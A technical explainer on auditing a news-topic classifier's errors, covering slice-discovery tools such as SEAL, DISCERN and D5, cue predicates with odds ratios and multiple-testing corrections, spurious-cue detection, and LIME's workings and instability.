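To group stories that are about the same thing but share few words, the auditor can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A clustering program can group texts with similar embeddings, and the auditor can then look for groups with high error rates. Researchers call this slice discovery. The embeddings can come from any public embedding model, so the auditor doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

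SEAL, a tool from Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), selects the texts on which the classifier did worst, usually the worst 1% or 2%, and clusters them using embeddings from the classifier's last hidden layer. An outside auditor would have to use public embeddings instead. GPT-3, a language model, then writes a short name for each cluster, and the researchers measured accuracy on every text in the test set that matched the name. For a model with 95% accuracy on Yelp reviews, the groups included reviews of film theatres (85% accuracy on 231 reviews) and waterfront businesses (72% on 11).

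The waterfront result is based on three errors in 11 reviews. A classifier with a 5% error rate would make at least three errors in about 1.5% of random groups of that size, so a tool that examines a hundred small groups should find one or two such groups by luck. The test also favours SEAL, because the group accuracy includes the errors that suggested the group.

Rajani and colleagues also found that GPT-3 gave large clusters uninformative names, such as "customer reviews of products", so they split the clusters until each had fewer than 25 texts. Another problem was that some clusters had names like "trashy movies" although the dataset labelled the reviews positive. In many of these clusters, the classifier's predictions were correct and the dataset's labels were wrong.

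### DISCERN and its descriptions

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) adds a check on the names given to the groups, and tests the method on AG News, questions sorted by type, and tweets about COVID-19. The method first clusters the texts of each reference label separately, usually into clusters of 10 to 60 texts, and keeps the clusters whose error rate is above the classifier's overall rate.

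An explainer, the language model GPT-3.5, reads texts from one such cluster and writes a one-line predicate that should fit them. An evaluator, the language model Mixtral, then reads texts from inside and outside the cluster, without knowing which are which, and judges whether each one fits the predicate. The explainer receives the texts from outside the cluster that the predicate matched and writes a narrower version. DISCERN accepts a predicate once it fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and fewer than 20% of those outside, and gives up after five rounds. Menon and Srivastava used two models because a language model tends to favour its own output.

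A predicate can pass these thresholds even if most of the stories it fits are outside the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 25 of the 500 Business stories. A predicate that fits 21 of the 25 and 94 of the other 475 would pass, but only 18% of the stories it fits would be in the cluster. The thresholds also test how well a predicate matches the cluster, not how well it matches the errors. If the classifier gets 30% of a cluster wrong, the predicate describes the correctly classified 70% just as well.

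In AG News, DISCERN found a cluster of Sci/Tech stories that the classifier often got wrong. Their subjects included a judge's rejection of a Pennsylvania law on blocking websites, a federal agency's claim to regulate internet telephone services, and cable companies' opposition to city-run broadband networks. GPT-3.5 first described them as Sci/Tech articles about legal and regulatory challenges in the internet and technology sectors. In the revised description, such issues "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider this more precise, but the improvement seems slight. An auditor could use either description to find the right stories, but neither identifies what in them misleads the classifier.

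To test whether descriptions help people, 24 workers recruited online saw either a description of a high-error cluster or examples from it, then decided whether new texts belonged to the cluster. Those who saw the description were right 79.2% of the time, against 62.5% for those who saw examples, and took slightly less time. So a sentence conveys a cluster's topic better than a handful of examples does. The study did not test whether the workers could tell which texts the classifier would get wrong, or whether the description had identified the cause of the errors.

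Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to repair classifiers. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 new training examples for AG News, and they retrained a small language model, DistilBERT, with these added:

| Training data | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|
| Original 1,500 stories | 75.8% |
| Plus examples modelled on the cluster's texts only | 80.7% |
| Plus examples using the first description | 81.0% |
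| Plus examples using the revised description | 83.4% |

Most of the gain came without any description. The classifier also had a lot of room to improve, since 1,500 stories is a tiny part of AG News, and even the simple word-count classifier in the Rubrix tutorial agreed with about 90% of the labels. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation set that supplied the clusters, so part of the gain might not carry over to new stories. Revision mattered less when they used the stronger GPT-4 as explainer, with the first description giving 86.4% accuracy and the revised one 86.9%.

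Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such repairs. For COVID-19 tweets, the typical error rate in the bad clusters fell from 72.7% to 27.8%, while overall accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%.

In another experiment, Menon and Srivastava chose real texts for people to label instead of generating examples. Choosing texts on which the classifier had low confidence usually improved it more than choosing texts that fitted the descriptions. Low confidence is therefore a good basis for choosing texts when the only aim is to improve accuracy, but an auditor who relied on it would overlook confident errors, such as stories wrongly given a Sports score of 0.96.

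### Whether the discovered groups are real faults

A cluster with a high error rate can have a convincing name that is wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with a model that detects objects in photographs. They showed 15 people groups of photographs found by two slice-discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, along with random collections of the model's errors for comparison. For each group, the participants described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly, giving 180 descriptions in total.

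To check each description, the researchers then found up to 40 other photographs that matched it and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on photographs of the same object in general. If someone had written that the model misses stop signs in snow, for example, the description counted as correct only if the model's accuracy was lower on snowy stop signs than on stop signs in general by more than a set margin.

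People who saw groups found by slice discovery programs wrote correct descriptions more often than people who saw random errors. But a description that fitted more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently.

A description can fit nearly every error and still be wrong, because the participants saw a group selected for its errors. Even if every missed stop sign in the group is covered in snow, the model may detect most other snowy stop signs. Similarly, a cluster of misfiled Business stories could all be about Spain even if the classifier handled most Spanish business news correctly.

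The study was small, and both programs date from 2022. Text may also be easier than photographs, because an auditor can count words exactly. Still, the result is a serious problem for methods that judge a slice by how well its members fit together, as DISCERN does with its 80% threshold.

### Newer methods and what they fix

One method is to compare the errors with correct predictions from the same class. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) did this for chest X-ray classifiers in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, without using the classifiers' internals. They planted faults so that they would know what the method should find. In one test, they trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung on data where tubes and other devices mostly appeared in patients without a collapsed lung. They clustered the test cases, then looked for words that were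 more common in the reports and records of misclassified cases than in those of correctly classified cases with the same diagnosis. These words included "tube" and "line".

For each planted fault, they measured how many of a slice's ten strongest members had the property they had planted. The share depended on whether they clustered images, reports, other records or a combination:

| Planted fault | Best slice found | All errors together |
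|---|---|---|
| Misleading link with devices | 54–64% | 47% |
| Too few side-view images in training | 62–91% | 30% |
| Wrong training labels | 36–74% | 67% |

The method worked best for the shortage of side views and was unreliable for the wrong labels, where only three of the seven combinations beat the comparison. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five slices per run and reported the one that best matched the planted fault, which an auditor who doesn't know the fault can't do.

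In the test with wrong labels, the planted property was a frontal view, but the word that stood out was "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word led to the right images. However, someone who took it literally would have blamed the machines. "Stadium" could mislead a news auditor in the same way.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of image generators, clusters of errors often lack coherence, and recent methods have turned to tagging inputs first. People or a language model list properties that might matter, tag every input, and then compare error rates. For the news audit, a language model could tag each story with the kinds of organisation it names, the event it reports and the country. The tags would probably include "sports club", which makes this method better suited to the club fault than clustering by general meaning. As with any list of tags, a property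 that nobody lists won't appear in the results.

People can also correct the groups as they form. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which toxic and non-toxic comments to label as inside or outside a given group, or slice. The labels were already in the dataset. For comments that mention women or Christians, a few hundred labels were enough for the program to identify the slice accurately. Comments that drew reactions such as "sad" or "disagree", which have no vocabulary in common, were much harder to identify. With the best settings, the program identified the "disagree" slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, about 2% of those available. Stories about club finance share many words, so they should be among the easier slices.

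*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a language model describing a cluster has no information about how the classifier reached its predictions, so its explanation may be plausible and wrong. The paper instead uses a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives the label from them, so that an error can be traced to a concept. An auditor who has to take the classifier as it is can't do this. The same objection applies to *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), in which a language model diagnoses each wrong answer and then sorts the diagnoses into categories. That makes some sense for models that write out their reasoning, but a news classifier returns a label and some scores, so a language model can only guess why a story went to Sports.

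One part of CB-SLICE, the ranking of which slices to read first, does work with outputs alone. Konforti and colleagues rank a slice higher if its errors all go to the same wrong label, and lower if it is very small. For example, a cluster of 20 Business stories that the classifier labelled Sports would rank above a cluster of 20 that it spread across all three wrong labels.

With any of these methods, the auditor still needs to check a description on new stories, as Johnson and colleagues did. These can come from the other 38,000 stories the news service logged that month. If the description is "business stories about sports organisations", the auditor searches the unread stories for ones that fit, has reviewers label them under the same rule, and compares the classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on other Business stories. The search must not use the classifier's predictions.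 If the auditor looked only among stories the classifier had labelled Sports, every Business story found would be an error, whatever the description.

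## Naming the cue that the errors share

Of the 40 Business stories that the classifier labelled Sports, 30 name a sports club, league or stadium. Suppose that 36 of the 40 also mention a sum of money, as do 450 of all 500 Business stories. The classifier then labelled 8% of the stories that mention money as Sports (36 of 450) and 8% of those that don't (4 of 50). Mentioning money therefore made no difference, even though more of the errors mention money than name a club, league or stadium. To compare cues this way, the auditor has to count them in all 500 stories.

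### Turning a note into a predicate

The notes from the first reading are usually too vague for the auditor to count the stories that fit them. "Feels like a sports story" means different things to different people, while "names a sports club, league or stadium" is true or false of each story. The auditor still has to decide, for example, whether a company's stadium sponsorship counts and whether one mention in the last paragraph is enough.

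Someone who can't see the predictions should then apply the predicate to all 500 Business stories. A person who knows that the classifier misfiled a story will look harder for a club in it, which makes the link between clubs and errors look stronger than it is. If two people apply the predicate to the same hundred stories, the auditor can measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, as for the reference labels.

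A program can apply some predicates more consistently than people. For example, it could search each story for a list of club names, though it would miss nicknames and might count "an arsenal of weapons" as a football club. It also can't easily check properties such as tone.

### The two-by-two table

The counts for the club predicate fit in a small table:

| Business stories | Labelled Sports | Given another label | Total |
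|---|---|---|---|
| Name a club, league or stadium | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Name none of these | 10 | 440 | 450 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Of the 50 stories with the cue, the classifier wrongly labelled 30 (60%) as Sports, compared with 10 of the 450 without it (2.2%). If the cue had no link with the prediction, we would expect about 4 of the 40 errors to fall in the 50 stories with the cue. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least this uneven is less than 1 in 10²⁵ by Fisher's exact test.

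The odds ratio summarises the table in one number. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't, so they are 30 to 20 with the cue and 10 to 440 without it:

(30 ÷ 20) ÷ (10 ÷ 440) = 66

An odds ratio of 1 means the cue and the error are not linked. Here the odds ratio is 66, but the error is only 27 times as likely with the cue as without it (60% against 2.2%). The odds ratio is still useful because it doesn't depend on how many errors the auditor chose to read. Suppose the auditor kept all 40 errors but only a tenth of the other stories, leaving 2 with the cue and 44 without it. The error rate for stories with the cue would appear to be 30 out of 32, or 94%, but the odds ratio would still be 66.

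With only 50 stories, the 60% is an estimate. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from 46% to 72% for 30 out of 50, and from 1.2% to 4.0% for 10 out of 450. These intervals are far apart, so the auditor can be confident of a large difference. The odds ratio of 66 is less certain, with an interval from about 28 to 154, so reporting it alone makes it look too exact.

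The exceptions are worth rereading. The 10 misfiled stories that name no club, including the sportswear company's near miss, may have several causes. The 20 stories that name a club but were not labelled Sports may mention it only once, or late in the text. This might suggest a narrower predicate, such as "names a club in the headline", but the auditor should test it on other stories, because some rule will fit almost any set of exceptions.

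### The problem of testing thousands of words

A person reading 40 stories might test ten predicates, but a program can test every word. Checking 5,000 words against each of 4 labels takes 20,000 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 1,000 of them would come out significant even if no word were linked to any label.

Ranking the words by their rates doesn't help, because a word that occurs in only one story, which happens to be misfiled, has an error rate of 100%. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistic that takes the number of occurrences into account:

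z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. They applied it to SNLI, the language-inference dataset whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one third. Because the dataset has 28,000 different words to test, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At their significance level of 1%, a word needs a z of about 5 to count as significant. A word that occurs 100 times must then have the same label about 57% of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

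A very large number of words passed the test, including some as ordinary as "for" and "to". To see whether such slight links affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues gave two trained models single-word inputs. In SNLI, a label's average probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly linked to it than for weakly linked words. For a different model and dataset, the difference was only 2 points. The number of words that pass also varies greatly. *CKBP v2* (2023), which covers a dataset of statements labelled plausible or implausible, reports that 83 of 3,852 words passed the same test.

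The Bonferroni correction makes even one false finding unlikely, but at a cost. With 20,000 tests at the 5% level, a word would need a p-value below 0.0000025, and many real cues would fail. An auditor who plans to check the findings anyway can tolerate a few false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all those that pass. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

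(k ÷ number of tests) × chosen rate

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each one, which is its position in the list divided by the number of tests, times the chosen false discovery rate. It finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and accepts that finding and all those before it. With 20,000 tests and a rate of 5%, the limit for the hundredth p-value is 100 ÷ 20,000 × 0.05 = 0.00025. If 100 words pass, the auditor should expect about 5 of them to be false, without knowing which.

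### Replication on held-out stories

These corrections only cover the tests that the auditor counts. People also try out and drop many ideas while reading, without recording them as tests. The simplest protection is to set half the stories aside at the start, search the other half, and retest the findings on the half set aside. If 1,000 chance findings were retested, only about 50 would pass at the 5% level. Real findings should mostly pass, though often with smaller effects, because the search favours words whose effects were inflated by chance in the first half.

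Ravuru and Srivastava combine these precautions. They apply Fisher's test, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and a minimum odds ratio to one part of the data, then retest on the rest. One cue that passed had an odds ratio of 10 with a label in the training data, but neither of the models they tested relied on it.

The table in the news audit counts the classifier's predictions, so it reflects the model's behaviour more directly than counts of training labels would. But the club cue came from reading the same 40 errors that appear in the table, so the auditor needs fresh Business stories from the other 38,000, found without using the predictions. If the classifier labelled 60 of 100 fresh stories with the cue as Sports, the interval for the rate would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

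### Language models that propose predicates

A language model that reads some misfiled stories alongside some correctly labelled ones can suggest a cue such as "names a sports club", which a search for single words would probably miss. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) developed an early version of this method. It prompted GPT-3 with five texts from each of two sets, chosen to represent the difference between the sets, since a set usually contains some texts that lack the property that distinguishes it. The method needs predicates that are true or false of a single text, so "mentions clubs more often than the other group does" would not work, because nobody can check it by reading one story.

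Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* and called the task D5. D5 starts with two sets of texts and a sentence explaining what the user wants to know, whereas DISCERN starts with a single cluster of texts. For the news audit, set A would be the 40 Business stories labelled Sports, set B would be the other 460, and the goal would be to learn what leads the classifier to choose Sports.

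The system first splits each set into an exploration half and a validation half, and works only with the exploration half. It gives a proposer, GPT-3, the goal and a few random texts from both sets, and GPT-3 lists hypotheses about how set A differs. The system repeats this with other texts until it has 60 hypotheses. A validator, a smaller language model called Flan-T5, then judges whether each hypothesis is true of each text in the exploration half. Zhong and colleagues had fine-tuned Flan-T5 to imitate crowd workers' judgements. The system discards hypotheses with a p-value above 0.001, then swaps the two sets and repeats the process.

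People check the survivors on the validation half. For a hypothesis h and a text x, T(h, x) is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), averaged over three crowd workers. The validity of the hypothesis is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over set A − average of T(h, x) over set B

If the workers' answers for the club predicate matched the two-by-two table, V would be 30/40 − 20/460 = 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. V measures how much more common the cue is among the errors than among the other stories, so it can be low for a serious but rare fault. A predicate that was true of 2 of the 40 errors and no other story would have a V of only 0.05, even though the classifier got both stories wrong.

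### How well D5 works

To find out whether the system could recover a known difference, Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems. In one of them, set A might be mostly about sport and set B mostly about art, while every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French. If the goal asks about topic, "is in English" is a wrong answer, although it separates the sets perfectly. Another language model judged whether the system's single best hypothesis had the same meaning as the right answer:

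| Set-up | GPT-3 as proposer | GPT-4 as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and validator | 12% | 27% |
| Validator only | 2% | 15% |
| Goal only | 4% | 8% |
| Neither | 1% | 5% |

When the model had a goal, checking the hypotheses against the texts roughly tripled the number of correct answers. The best version still failed on nearly three quarters of the problems. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but the benefit of checking is a reason not to accept a fluent hypothesis without testing it.

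Zhong and colleagues also collected 675 real problems, with 4.4 million texts in total. The system produced 3,296 discoveries, too many for people to check. They picked 21 that were relevant, easy to judge and likely to reach significance, and paid crowd workers about $1,500 to judge them on validation texts. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10%, 13 remained significant. The success rate among all 3,296 was probably lower, given how they chose the 21.

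The automatic validity scores ranked the discoveries fairly similarly to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 71%. But in the five examples described in most detail, the automatic score was between 1.4 and 3 times the human one. For the discovery that one airline's reviews "mention lack of legroom" more often than another's, the automatic score was 0.38 and the human score was 0.16. An auditor who uses a language model to count the inputs that fit the club predicate should therefore have people recount a sample.

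One of the 13 discoveries concerned classifier errors. Zhong and colleagues trained one model on SNLI and another on MNLI, a more varied dataset for the same task, and compared the MNLI examples that only one of them got right. They report that an informal tone was more common in the examples that only the SNLI model got right. They suggest this is because MNLI contains more informal text, which helped the MNLI model, but that would produce the opposite result. Whichever statement is mistaken, it is easy to find a plausible reason for a difference in either direction.

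They also warn that D5 finds correlations, not causes. In a collection of happy moments, women mentioned children or family more often than men did. This might show that family mattered more to them, or only that they mentioned people of all kinds more often. The club predicate has a similar weakness. Stories that name a club also tend to contain words such as "season" and "fans", so the classifier may be responding to those words rather than to the name.

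Statistical validation doesn't guarantee that a predicate names the right property, either. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared a language model with a copy instructed to adopt a persona. One model proposed a difference after seeing 20 pairs of answers, and a second scored new answers for that difference with their sources hidden. Almost every proposal passed at a Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery rate of 5%. But on average only about 65% of the groups of prompts yielded a proposal that described the persona. Most of the other proposals described a related but less specific trait that also separated the two models.

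When the differences were smaller, fewer proposals passed. Pope and colleagues also compared a model before and after an edit to its stored knowledge, and on one set of prompts an average of only 41 of 135 proposals passed. Researchers can now generate many hypotheses easily, so they also need to be able to test many. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) makes this point about research on text in general.

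*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* describes a newer way to find candidates. The method trains a network to rewrite text embeddings as lists of features that people can interpret. It selects the features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model name them. On artificial data, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than those of other methods. In the news audit, the outcome could be whether the classifier predicted Sports.

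### The same comparison without reference labels

That last example needs no reference labels, and neither does D5 if the auditor changes the two sets. Set A becomes the 435 stories, out of the sample of 2,000, that the classifier labelled Sports, and set B becomes the other 1,565. The resulting predicates describe what goes with a Sports prediction, whether or not it is correct.

Most of the descriptions will be unremarkable, since 380 of the 435 stories really are about sport. "Reports the result of a match" and "names a sports club" will probably both have a high validity. The auditor can't tell from the scores that only the first is a good reason to choose Sports.

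It helps to narrow both sets to stories whose main event is clearly Business under the written rule, such as borrowing or earnings, before comparing those the classifier labelled Sports with the rest. People or a language model that can't see the predictions can select these stories. The stories are unlabelled, but the rule implies the correct label for nearly all of them. In this comparison, "names a sports club" should stand out, and match results should largely disappear. But if the selection includes many real sports stories, the same predicate will stand out even for a classifier with no fault.

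### Genuine cues and spurious ones

A strong link between a cue and a label is a fault only if the cue shouldn't decide the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) give the example that "wonderful" and "Spielberg" both go with positive film reviews, but only "wonderful" expresses approval. They count a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. Two people who sorted words by this definition agreed on 96% of them.

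To automate the decision, they look for pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible except for the word in question. For each sentence s that contains the word w, a program removes the word, takes up to five words on either side, and finds the most similar context in a sentence s* that doesn't contain w. The estimated effect of the word is the average difference between the labels of the two sentences, where positive is 1 and negative is −1:

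τ(w) = average of (label of s − label of s*)

A sentence praising a film made under Spielberg's direction might match one about a film made under Kevin's. If both are positive, the difference is 0, which suggests that the director's name doesn't decide the label. In another of their pairs, the positive sentence begins by calling a certain kind of film "refreshing" to see, and the negative one calls it "rare" to see. The difference is 2, which is evidence that "refreshing" is genuine. But the rest of the two sentences may also differ, so a single pair is only weak evidence.

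Because the matches vary in quality, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using τ along with the closeness of the matches and several related measures. They hand-labelled roughly 110 to 260 words per dataset to train it. On four datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. At 0.66, the classifier ranks about a third of such pairs the wrong way round, often because a word occurs too seldom to have good matches. The ranking is useful for deciding which of several hundred words to look at first, but a person should still decide whether each word is spurious.

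They also removed suspected spurious words from simple word-count classifiers. AUC rose by up to 0.2 for film reviews and 0.3 for book reviews on sentences where the words had been misleading, but fell by about 0.2 on sentences where the words had pointed to the right label. Overall performance declined because the second kind of sentence was more common. This is another reason not to judge a repair by overall performance.

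In an audit, every story has a prediction as well as a reference label, so the auditor can extend Wang and Culotta's matching to compare both. For example, the auditor could match a story about a club's bond issue with one about a hospital's. If both reference labels are Business but the classifier predicts Sports for the club and Business for the hospital, the club's name is affecting the prediction when it shouldn't. This still compares two different stories, which may differ in other ways.

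Gardner and colleagues reject the distinction between genuine and spurious words for tasks that require an understanding of language. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative or sarcastic review, so in their view no single word should provide information about the label. They accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately. A news service mainly wants its stories filed correctly, so Wang and Culotta's definition suits an audit better, and auditors can use the written rule to settle doubtful cases. Under that rule, a club's name is spurious for a story about bonds. Gardner and colleagues' objection is still useful because genuine cues cause errors too. A classifier that labelled every story containing "earnings" as Business would misfile a report that used the word for a tennis player's prize money.

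### Searching with scores alone

Unlike these methods, which all need a collection of inputs, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) looks for an image classifier's cues using only the scores the classifier returns. It needs no photographs, training data or access to the model's internals.

The search starts with a vague description, such as a picture of a random object. An image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier gives the picture a score for the label under study. The program compares this score with a moving average of earlier scores to check whether it is improving, and with a threshold to measure how far away it still is. It turns these comparisons into a short instruction, such as to continue in the same direction with small changes. One language model suggests how to revise the description, a second rewrites it, and the cycle repeats. The search stops after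 1,000 rounds, or once the classifier has chosen the target label for ten pictures in a row.

The program also stores the best descriptions in a memory and breaks them into words. It generates a picture from each word alone and records its score, so the final list shows which single ideas the classifier associates with the label. In a small test on ten labels, similarity between the list and the true label names was 0.90 with this memory and 0.50 without it.

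Some of the cues were clearly unintended. Water, waves and sea animals could trigger the label "snorkel" even with no snorkel in the picture. Another classifier gave the label "space bar" to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible. A variant of the search captioned the high-scoring pictures for classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and found "water" and "branch", which match a known bias in the dataset.

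Carnemolla and colleagues then used such words to sort the bird training images into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the developers knew the true groups. The words were accurate enough to guide the repair, although the repair also required the training images.

Other results are harder to interpret. Carnemolla and colleagues measure success partly by how closely the words match the label's name, but argue that a poor match may reflect the classifier's bias rather than a failed search. That may be true in some cases, but the score alone isn't enough to identify them. The image generator also has its own associations. If it usually adds water when asked for a snorkel, a high score for the picture doesn't show whether the classifier recognised the snorkel or the water.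 The single-word pictures help to separate the two, but a picture made from the word "water" may contain other things too.

The method also depends on cues that people can put into words. It often failed on howler monkeys, where the classifier seemed to depend on fine textures in the foliage. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full search of 1,000 rounds takes over four hours for one label. Because the pictures are artificial, a search can show that water raises the snorkel score but not how often the problem occurs in real photographs.

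An auditor could try a similar search on the news classifier, with a language model writing stories in place of the image generator. An unconstrained search for a high Sports score would probably end in ordinary match reports, so the auditor would have to require every story to be about borrowing or earnings, and check that each one still belonged under Business when its Sports score rose.

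## Word-level explanations and an audit of a news classifier

The methods described so far find a cue by comparing many stories. An auditor who can submit altered stories can also estimate how much each word in a single misfiled story raised or lowered its Sports score. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works on any classifier that returns scores. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), it remains popular because of this flexibility and its speed, although its results are known to vary between runs.

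### How LIME works

LIME makes thousands of copies of a story with words deleted at random and gets the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the words that remain. The formula has a weight for each word, and the words with the largest weights are the explanation.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard program, which makes 5,000 copies of the story by default. For each copy, it picks at random how many of the story's distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so a club's name disappears even if the story mentions it ten times.

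Copies that have lost only a few words count for more, because the aim is to explain how the classifier behaves close to the original story. If a story has d distinct words and a copy has lost s of them, the weight of the copy is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² ÷ (2 × 0.25²))

The 0.25 is the default width. With a larger width, copies that have lost many words count for more. LIME then looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

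sum over all copies of π × (f − g)² + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score for a copy and g is the formula's prediction of that score. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty that limits the formula to a fixed number of words, because an explanation with hundreds of words would be too hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues used limits of six or ten words.

Take the headline "Rovers sell stadium bonds", about an invented football club. It belongs under Business, but suppose the classifier gives it a Sports score of 0.80. Five of the altered copies might score as follows:

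| Text | Words deleted | Sports score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers sell stadium bonds | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| sell stadium bonds | 1 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Rovers sell stadium | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Rovers bonds | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| stadium | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| bonds | 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Deleting "Rovers" lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.30, so the word contributes 0.50. Deleting "bonds" raises it from 0.80 to 0.95, so that word contributes −0.15. The other rows give the remaining numbers:

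Sports score = 0.25 + 0.50 × Rovers + 0.20 × stadium + 0 × sell − 0.15 × bonds

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. This formula fits every row exactly, so the weights in the last column make no difference. Usually no formula of this kind can fit all the scores, and then the weights matter.

The explanation covers only this headline. The auditor could check whether "Rovers" is typical by running LIME on the 30 misfiled stories that name a club, league or stadium, and on the 20 such stories that the classifier did not label Sports. If club names raise the Sports score in both groups, the classifier probably responds to them in general, and other words outweighed them in the 20 stories not labelled Sports.

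### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each word as making its own separate contribution, which it adds up. Suppose instead that the classifier gives a Sports score of 0.9 to any text containing "Rovers" or "stadium", and 0.1 to everything else. Deleting either word from the headline would then change nothing, because the other would keep the score at 0.9. With the default settings and enough copies, LIME would give these results:

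| | Contribution in LIME's formula | Change in the real score if only this word goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 0.29 | 0 |
| stadium | 0.29 | 0 |
| sell | 0.06 | 0 |
| bonds | 0.06 | 0 |

LIME picks out the right two words. But an auditor who read the table literally would expect the score to fall by 0.29 without "Rovers", and would think that "sell" and "bonds", which the classifier ignores, raise the score a little. The formula also predicts a score of 1.08 for the original headline, which is impossible. News stories about clubs often have this kind of redundancy, so LIME's numbers are good for choosing which words to test, but not for predicting the results.

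Deleting many words at once helps here, because an auditor who removed one word at a time from the headline would see no change and might conclude that none of the words mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, so they knew which words mattered. A method that removed single words did badly on decision trees, where either of two words is often enough for the same label. LIME, which deletes many at once, found over 90% of the words that mattered.

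Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, given enough copies, LIME also gives sensible answers for two simple kinds of model. If a model checks whether certain words are present, LIME gives those words large numbers and the rest small ones. If a model adds up word scores, as the University of Pennsylvania's exercise does, LIME gives each word a number roughly proportional to its contribution. No such proof exists for the neural networks that most news classifiers now use.

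LIME can also miss cues that aren't words. eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a software library that includes a version of LIME, demonstrates this with an artificial classifier that chose its medical label if a text contained "medication" or had an odd number of characters. LIME found "medication" but not the rule about length. Many real cues aren't words either. In the language-inference models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, the cue with the largest effect was an overlap of more than two words between the premise and the hypothesis, which no single word would have revealed. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of entailment by about 15 percentage points.

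The auditor can check for this problem by comparing the formula's predictions with the classifier's on altered copies that weren't used to fit the formula. In the length example, the two chose the same label only 79% of the time, with copies closer to the original counting for more, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier earlier in the tutorial. But an explanation can be wrong even when the predictions match well. Another classifier in the tutorial used fragments of words, and the explanation was wrong about how it worked although the match was 92%. If the copies never vary the feature a classifier relies on, the formula can match the classifier on all of them without identifying that feature.

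The copies are also very unlike real stories. About half of them have lost more than half their distinct words, and a copy missing exactly half still has a weight of 0.50. A classifier trained on complete articles may treat these fragments differently, and the formula would then describe its behaviour on fragments rather than real stories.

### Different answers from different runs

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same story can give different explanations. This hardly matters for a four-word headline, which has only 16 possible versions, including the original and the empty text. A story with 300 distinct words has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions, so 5,000 copies are a tiny sample.

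*S-LIME* (2021) describes an experiment on medical data that ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction and listed the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. The other two varied between runs, so someone who ran LIME once could easily have investigated the wrong features.

More copies help, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tests LIME on three widely used text classifiers with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies, and criticises earlier studies for using as few as 500. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate a number that guarantees a stable answer, but it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. This is a cautious upper limit, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but long stories do need more copies than short ones.

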